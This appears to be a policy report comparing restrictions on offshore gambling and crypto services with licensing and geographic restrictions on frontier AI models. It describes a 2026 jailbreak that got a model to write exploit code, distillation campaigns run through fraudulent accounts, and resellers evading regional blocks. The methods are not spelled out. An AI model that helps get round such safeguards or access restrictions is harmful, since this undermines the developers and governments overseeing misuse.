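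An executive can be arrested abroad years after an alleged offence. Spanish police arrested Phillips on a family holiday, more than four years after the trades. Phillips was assaulted several times during a month in a maximum-security prison there, then returned to Britain and agreed to go to the US. Anello and Albert criticise American courts for paying little attention to such hardships. A prosecution like this also needs help from other governments. The US has unusual power to get it because so many foreign firms need dollars and American banks. The Dutch or Swedish regulator could not expect the same results.

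App stores played little part in the American cases, but there is some evidence from India that removing an operator's app can push it to register. In January 2024 Apple and Google removed Binance and several other offshore crypto exchanges from their Indian stores, after the government accused the exchanges of operating without registering. Binance registered later that year and paid a fine of about $2 million. India had also moved to block the exchanges' websites, so the app removals may not have been the only reason Binance registered. Binance wanted to keep a very large market, and a company with few Indian customers might have left instead.

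Goldsmith and Wu use music as their example of licensed products. Record companies sued file-sharing services and thousands of individual users, and Apple's iTunes then succeeded by selling songs lawfully. Kerr replied that file-sharing remained very common. A licensed product can succeed while its unlicensed rival stays popular. Kalshi, for example, grew very quickly while Polymarket's offshore exchange kept much of its business.

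### When restrictions held

Whether a restriction has worked depends on its purpose. Kerr observes that copyright law can work with modest compliance, because publishers only need to sell enough to make new work worthwhile, whereas censorship fails if millions of people evade it. The Dutch gambling market looks successful if the aim is to keep most players on licensed sites, but much less so if it is to protect the people who lose the most. If success means a large and lasting fall in offshore use, four conditions seem to have made it more likely.

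Restrictions worked better against a few large suppliers than against many small ones. A single case removed the three biggest poker sites, while Australia has to keep blocking new gambling sites. But a concentrated market helps only if no offshore rival is ready to take the customers, and in crypto derivatives Binance took the lead from BitMEX.

Enforcement also depended on the operator needing something the government controlled. Poker sites needed American banks to collect deposits, whereas crypto exchanges could largely do without them. China's ban on bitcoin mining doesn't fit this pattern well, because many miners apparently kept working even though the state controlled the power grid. Controlling something operators need is of limited use if officials can't tell which customers to cut off.

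Companies that wanted to operate legally in the future were easier to influence. The London-listed gambling firms left the US within weeks, and Bovada withdrew from several states after receiving letters. Binance also wanted a lawful American business, but it still helped its biggest American customers stay on its offshore exchange. The prospect of a licence restrains a company only if it believes that breaking the rules now will keep it from getting that licence later. PokerStars and Polymarket both entered the licensed market after breaking the rules, which gives other companies reason to doubt that they would be shut out.

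A licensed substitute helped most when users already liked it, as with the offshore brands that Ontario licensed. But American spending on online gambling fell by more than half between 2005 and 2012, when there was almost no licensed substitute for online poker or casino games, so a government that is content for people to gamble less may not need one. In the Netherlands, offshore sites still take nearly half of the money even though licensed substitutes exist. Those substitutes may suit most customers but not the heaviest spenders.

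## Is any government licensing frontier models?

China comes closest to licensing frontier models, because a company there must register a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public. The US has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 its use of export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. The EU can fine developers that break its rules on frontier models, but developers do not need its approval before releasing one.

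### What a licence could cover

A government could require permission before a developer trains a model, releases it or gives particular people access to it. Permission to train would cover even models that are never released. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, so a regulator would have to use something it can measure in advance, such as computing power, to decide which projects need permission. Permission to release can depend on tests of the finished model. For an open-weight model, the release decision is also the regulator's last chance to act. Rules on access can continue after release, but they work only for hosted models.

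Licensing became a serious proposal in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse, and that models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to enforce the standards, including licences. It also warned that licensing could protect established companies from competition.

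Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that September. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, and a licence would depend on testing and risk management. The senators separately called for export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia. Congress did not enact the framework. In 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control as a partial substitute for a licence.

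### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump began his second term by repealing his predecessor's rules on AI safety testing. His administration became more cautious after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. Trump first delayed an order on advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June.

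The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to those partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release.

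Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. This prevents agencies from citing the section as their authority, but another clause preserves the powers they already have. The clause is therefore narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The legal site Just Security pointed out that the president would have needed an existing or new statute to create a permit system lawfully. Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on an existing statute.

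### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any "foreign person". US export law uses that term for people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, wherever they are. Giving controlled technology to such a person inside the US counts as a "deemed export" to their home country. The letter therefore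 covered both a customer in Paris and a French engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not cover. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and was trying to take Fable off the market entirely. That is plausible, because an official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

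### Reasons and objections

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended the letter by saying that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The White House called the restrictions "a last resort", according to the think tank CEPA.

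Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House (S&P Global (2026)).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the evidence and procedure behind the directive. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known flaws. It argued that no model can resist every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to all developers would therefore stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process.

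Anthropic later tried the exploit from Amazon's report on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, restricting Fable did little to stop an attacker who could use one of the others. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the letter contained no technical findings to compare with its results. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

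Some critics suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the export letter as proof that he was right to break with Anthropic. But within two weeks the government also asked OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Defense Department, to limit its next model. Officials may have both disliked Anthropic and worried about hacking.

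### Is using a hosted model an export?

The legal dispute was about whether remote use of a model counts as an export, because Fable's users get its answers but never its weights. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

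The government can argue that access to a model leaks technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers a program's source code, which people can read, but excludes the version a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make that version a controlled export, the possibility of distillation probably should not make access to a model one either.

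The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's broader case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. This argument is strongest for the weights. But Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

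Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions about the decision. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice steps in the statute. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that the kind of letter the department had used did not require one. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the restrictions but dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court ruled on the government's theory in that case.

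### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to the model worldwide the next day.

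By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide computing power for official tests. A regulator might well write such promises into a licence, but Anthropic made them in a blog post, and other developers had no equivalent duty.

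OpenAI accepted limits without receiving an export letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, Altman called this "bad news" and said officials had requested it. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)), so fear of similar treatment may not fully explain why it accepted the limits. The company said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026)).

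On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." By then OpenAI had waited 12 days to launch, although according to the official it could have done so at any time.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with more than ten companies on 4 August. It told them that it would not publish the details, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The framework covers only closed models. Two people at the meeting said that the government would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models, although developers cannot withdraw those models if a test comes too late.

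A company that has not seen the framework cannot prepare for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favours the large companies that have seen it. The civil-liberties group Protect Democracy sued for the records and in September received 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

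The developers disagree about what should replace it. According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants a single federal standard that overrides state laws, and Google proposes an independent body to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on models themselves and argue that open-weight models improve competition and security. Each proposal suits its developer's business to some extent. For example, a release licence would burden a company that publishes weights more than a company that sells only hosted access.

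### Is this licensing?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress says that the US now has a licensing system in all but name, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been justified, but objects to a president holding this power without a statute, published rules or court review. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also attacks the restrictions, and adds that US "know your customer" law applies to financial firms and gives AI companies no system for checking their users.

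Transformer supports government oversight of dangerous models but calls this "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The Cato Institute (2026) concludes instead that any pre-approval system would let officials punish companies they dislike.

Defenders of the policy deny that it is licensing. The White House official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Sacks, who defended the restrictions on Fable, mocked proposals from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks's two positions are compatible if using emergency powers to restrict one dangerous product is different from requiring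 a permit for every product.

Kessler weakened that defence when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. A request is not really voluntary if a company can lose its market by refusing. It would now be very risky for an American developer to release a closed model with strong hacking abilities against the government's wishes.

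But a developer gets much less from this arrangement than from a real licence. Kalshi could challenge the CFTC's refusal in court, whereas OpenAI received only a request, which it could hardly appeal. A gambling company can read the conditions of a licence before it invests, and can usually rely on the licence once it has one, but Lutnick could change Anthropic's list of approved customers whenever he wanted.

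### Rules for foreign providers

An export licence permits a company to supply foreigners, unlike a gambling licence, which permits it to serve a country's own residents. The letter to Anthropic therefore had no effect on a Chinese company that offered its own model to Americans. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions separate US powers, designed for imports, over information technology from foreign adversaries. Those powers would suit foreign models better, but the department did not use them in June. European and Chinese rules apply to any provider that serves the local market.

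| Regime | Before release | After release | A foreign provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | No legal duty; developers may offer early access | Officials can turn to other powers | No duty to take part |
| US export controls | A licence to supply foreigners, if the government demands one | Officials can change the terms | Little effect on a foreign model offered to Americans |
| EU AI Act | Documents and safety duties, but no approval | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal | Same duties as a European company |
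| China's registration rule | Security assessment and registration | Orders to correct or stop the service | Must comply or face blocking |

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company outside the EU must usually appoint an EU representative first, which gives regulators someone to contact. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

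These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act regulates the release of models but doesn't license it, because a developer can release a model first and defend that decision afterwards.

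The Commission's power over a foreign company depends on how much the company wants European customers. Some companies have withheld or delayed products there. Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model excluded people and companies based in the EU, though they could still use products that others built with those versions. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025, and OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the EU more than two months after the US. These cases are weak evidence about the effects of the AI Act itself, because its duties for general-purpose models were not yet in force. Meta's dispute with European regulators was mainly about data protection, and Apple blamed competition law. But the cases do show that companies sometimes choose withdrawal, the fourth ending in Lancieri and colleagues' game, and that it can be temporary.

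Since August 2023, China has required providers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials interpret this broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots, and in practice they test a service before allowing it to launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must check 1,000 answers by hand and find at least 90% acceptable. The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products people can use and what content those products can produce.

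Registration works like a release licence, but its main purpose is to control content. The standard covers political subjects at length, along with discrimination, privacy and copyright, whereas the US order deals with hacking. The rule exempts research and services that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a powerful model, use it internally or sell access only abroad without registering it under this rule.

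For foreign providers, the rule works much like Australia's ban on online casinos. The agency can ask other authorities to block a foreign service that breaks it. The main US developers do not offer their models in mainland China, though resellers there supply access to some of them. A foreign company can gain lawful access by working with a Chinese company whose model has already passed. Apple, for example, chose Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China.

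## Do geographic restrictions on AI services keep people out?

Geographic restrictions on AI services have not kept determined users out, though they probably turn away many casual ones. Scientists in China were using ChatGPT within months of its launch, although its developer, OpenAI, refused Chinese customers. By 2026, resellers in China were selling access to Anthropic's Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Tests of similar sellers suggest that some customers don't get the model they pay for.

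Some geographic restrictions come from the provider, as when Anthropic refuses customers in China. Others come from the customer's own government, as when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. A government block is closer to gambling law, because the state is trying to protect its residents from a foreign service. A provider's refusal is more like an export control, and the customer's government may not care whether it works. Both kinds apply in China, where the government's own rules also keep ChatGPT out, so evidence from there can't show how much effect each has.

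### ChatGPT in scientific papers

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) provides the best early evidence on provider restrictions. To open an account for early versions of ChatGPT, a user needed a phone number and internet address in a permitted country, which ruled out China, Russia and Iran. If the restriction worked, scientists in those countries should have used ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere.

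Bao and colleagues could not see who had an account, so they looked for traces of ChatGPT in scientists' writing. They took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT's launch, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the polished versions. ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The classifier was more accurate than two commercial detectors, and its error rate was not significantly higher for countries without access. Bao and colleagues then applied it to preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review.

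By August 2023 the classifier found signs of ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of preprints. The share was 22.3% for preprints from China and 11.1% for those from countries with legal access. The table shows how much more often the classifier flagged preprints from restricted countries, after adjusting for subject and month.

| Preprints compared | 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | Whole period, to March 2024 |
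|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | +7.9 percentage points |
| Physics, maths, computing and related fields | −2.1 points (not significant) | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.2 points |

Bao and colleagues treat the early weeks separately because ChatGPT was then the only major public chatbot, so any use the classifier found was almost certainly of ChatGPT. Ernie Bot, the first big Chinese alternative, did not open to the general public until the end of August 2023, after the gap had appeared.

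These results show that many scientists got round the restriction, but not how many would have used ChatGPT without it. Chinese scientists who publish in English have more to gain from a writing assistant than British ones do. If 45% of Chinese abstracts would have involved ChatGPT under free access, the observed 22% would mean the restriction roughly halved its use. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing Asian countries with a similar need for help in English, and still found higher use where OpenAI refused customers. But over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours, where scientists may face different pressure to publish.

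The early weeks don't answer the question either, because there was so little use to compare. In biology and medicine, the classifier flagged about 2.6% of non-computational preprints from countries with access, but it had already flagged 2% of preprints before ChatGPT existed. Most of the 2.1-point gap in physics, maths and computing also existed before ChatGPT, when the classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% of preprints from countries with access and 2.8% from those without.

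The study also counts papers rather than how much people use ChatGPT. Polishing an abstract takes a minute, and one person with an account can do it for a whole laboratory, so a restriction that stopped most people from using ChatGPT all day for programming could leave these figures unchanged. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may be unusually good at finding workarounds, and that scientists with legal access may use ChatGPT more for other tasks. Their conclusion that the restriction was "ineffective" in science therefore goes a little further than their data.

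### Anthropic's restrictions since 2025

Anthropic has gone further than most providers to keep Chinese customers out. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended Anthropic's ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions such as China. The rule applies wherever those companies operate, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore isn't allowed to buy access.

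In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It does not check everyone, which helps explain why it could not sort its customers by nationality when the June order on Fable and Mythos required it to.

The restrictions have not kept out Chinese AI developers, by Anthropic's own account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic also found a resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

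Large Chinese companies outside that group reportedly got access too. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, names Ant Group and ByteDance and says Anthropic stepped up its detection in response. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) attributes the story to the Financial Times and adds that in June Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a very large distillation campaign.

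Anthropic has a better reason to enforce its restrictions than Binance had. Binance's American traders made its exchange more attractive to everyone else, whereas a Chinese developer that copies Claude's abilities becomes a stronger competitor. But ordinary Chinese subscribers still bring in money, and Anthropic sends them mixed signals. *Claude封号简史* (袁 2026) reports that Claude recently added a simplified Chinese interface, payment through the Chinese card network UnionPay, and China as a billing region, although people in mainland China are still not allowed to use it. Some of these features would also suit Chinese speakers abroad.

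Enforcement has increased. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to the January and July editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Those totals cover every kind of violation, including spam and fraud, so they don't show how many Chinese users lost access. Some bans were mistakes. 袁 reports that about 42,000 of the 398,000 users who appealed in the first half of 2026 succeeded. One user in mainland China, who had worried for over a year about being banned for being Chinese, lost the account because Anthropic's system classified the user as under 18.

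Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that customers it later identified as violating its policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). Its revenue for those months was $33.2 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026), so these customers spent about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

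袁 infers that Chinese users contributed a large part of this figure, which is plausible, but Anthropic did not identify the customers. The figure isn't an upper limit on Chinese spending either, because it leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

### The market for Claude in China

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, is the most detailed account of how Chinese customers buy Claude. It describes a chain of small businesses, most of which handle only one or two steps. The best-known link is the "transfer station", a reseller that passes a customer's requests to Anthropic and takes payment in yuan. If Anthropic shuts one reseller down, another can usually replace it quickly.

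Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of this market. Resellers advertise openly, and public lists rank them by price and reliability. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (October 2026) describes rapid growth. Qian also notes that Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026, which may mean that some of those users were really in China, though it is hard to say how many because Singapore is also a rich business centre.

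The buyers include professors, students, hobbyists, independent programmers and companies, a much more varied group than Anthropic's report on AI developers suggests. Some build products on Claude, and others resell their access in smaller amounts.

Resellers commonly charge 1 yuan for $1 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 86%. Qian reports typical discounts of 70% to 90%, and some sellers charge even less. Resellers can afford this partly because they divide up flat-rate subscriptions and buy other people's unused allowances. Some accounts are opened with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Other sellers save money by secretly supplying a cheaper model.

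Resellers may also profit from their customers' data. A reseller can read and store everything that passes through its server, which for a programmer may include an employer's source code and detailed records of how Claude solved a problem. Those records are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that sellers offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. Qian found no proof that sellers collect and sell them systematically. Some users also fear fraud or blackmail.

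In the inequality from the start of the report, a Chinese customer gets a large saving (*S*) and a product they couldn't otherwise get (*V*). The expected penalty (*P*) is close to zero. Unregistered AI services are illegal in China, but Qian thinks the government has little interest in stopping developers from using American models, and small resellers mostly escape punishment. That leaves *L*, the expected loss from fraud, as the main reason not to buy.

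### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the first systematic audit of unofficial sellers. They found 17 services that offered leading models without the developers' regional limits, and traced them to 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17. Four had closed by the time the audit came out.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the most popular services in depth between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each, for 24 tests in total, and compared the answers with those from the official services. They also fingerprinted each model by sending it selected questions and matching its answers to a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests (46%), the fingerprint did not match the advertised model. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged genuine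 ones 3% of the time, so false alarms would explain fewer than one of the 11 mismatches.

Two of the services sold a model as GPT-5 that looked more like GLM-4, a small open-weight Chinese model. Other mismatches are harder to explain as cheating. In four cases, the fingerprint pointed to a newer or larger model from the same developer than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know what the sellers intended.

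The largest drop in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on a medical exam, while the versions from all three sellers scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers supplied the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. Qian is not quite right to present this result as evidence of model swapping, or to say that the researchers audited all 17 services. The audit did not test Claude, so it is only indirect evidence about the market Qian describes.

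Across the 24 tests, a seller's price did not predict how far accuracy fell, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "market for lemons", George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, so honest sellers struggle to charge what a good product is worth. Testing may eventually help. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which a cheaper model is more likely to answer differently. In trials it caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money, and wrongly rejected none of the 16 genuine services.

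This resembles fraud on offshore exchanges. Full Tilt's players could not tell that the money they were playing with was missing, and crypto traders could not tell which trades were fake. An AI customer usually has less money at risk, but may act on a wrong medical or legal answer or disclose confidential work. The customer also has fewer safe alternatives. A British gambler who fears fraud can move to a licensed site, but a programmer in Shanghai has no official way to buy Claude and would have to use a different model.

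Substitution also makes leakage look larger than it is, as fake trades do in crypto. If a reseller sells a Chinese model under Claude's name, the restriction has still kept the customer from reaching Claude, even though the sale looks like leakage.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 its data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the lack of a legal basis for training on that data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age confirmation. The ban got OpenAI to make these changes because the company wanted Italian customers and could easily meet the regulator's demands.

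In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the sudden ban affected programmers. They used hourly records of code from more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, to compare changes in Italy with those in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on traffic through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass blocks.

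The 50% fall calls for caution because the same economists later found a more complicated result in a larger sample. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The beginners may have improved because they were no longer wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

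Some programmers evidently got round the ban, but the recovery in the first study could also have come from others going back to working without ChatGPT or switching to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant still available in Italy. Neither study directly measured how many Italians kept using ChatGPT, and a four-week block is weak evidence of what a permanent one would do.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

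The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous worldwide in January 2025, and several governments restricted it within weeks. The Italian regulator asked what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, so the regulator ordered it to stop processing their data. DeepSeek's app also disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to both companies as illegal content to try to get it removed in Germany.

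DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. It suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025, on the advice of the privacy regulator, which later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. The app returned to Korean app stores on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. During the suspension, people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked.

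South Korean data show why it is hard to judge such a restriction from usage alone. The tracking firm Mobile Index estimated that the app's daily users fell from about 192,000 on 28 January to 75,000 on 4 February, a drop of 61% in a week. This drop came before the suspension, so comparing January with March would overstate the suspension's effect, because most of the decline came from fading curiosity.

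Australia, Taiwan and several US states took the narrower step of banning DeepSeek from government devices. An employer can enforce such a ban fairly well because it controls the machines, but the ban doesn't stop officials from using DeepSeek on their own phones.

The purpose of these restrictions also affects what counts as leakage. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and companies outside China soon offered the same models from their own servers. A Korean who uses one of those services gets around a restriction meant to block the model's answers, but not one meant to keep personal data from going to China.

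### Do leaky barriers still help?

Defenders of geographic restrictions can accept this evidence that people get around them and still argue that the restrictions raise costs, reduce use and expose the remaining users to monitoring. Qian agrees that they raise costs, but adds that higher costs create a profitable market for anyone who can offer cheaper access.

In China, resellers charge far less than Anthropic does, so the restrictions have not made access more expensive, but they have made it less reliable and less private. A hobbyist may not mind, but a bank or carmaker has good reason not to send its code through an anonymous reseller. The restrictions may therefore keep out large, cautious companies more effectively than individuals, although the reports about Ant Group and ByteDance show that size alone doesn't guarantee compliance.

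Some evidence suggests that restrictions reduce use among the general public. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the AI market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with much lower shares in most of Europe and North America. American services are restricted or hard to get in all four countries. DeepSeek is free and works well in Chinese, which helps explain its share in China, but language can't explain its share in Cuba, where many people seem to have chosen the chatbot that was easiest to get. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and estimated these shares from incomplete data, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

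Some evidence also supports the argument about monitoring. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, so detection did not immediately end the copying. Resale also makes monitoring harder, because Anthropic sees the reseller rather than the customer, and someone planning serious harm could spread a request over many accounts. Qian worries that terrorists could use the resale market.

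Anthropic could test some of these claims with data it already has, and outside researchers could test others:

- **Volume:** Anthropic could estimate how many tokens go to users in China from their working hours and language, much as Harry Crane estimated American trading on Polymarket. Comparing the months before and after September 2025 would help to show what the ownership rule achieved.
- **Cost:** Researchers could buy access from the same resellers every week and test whether the model is genuine. If identity checks work, the price of real Claude should rise after each tightening, or the service should fail more often.
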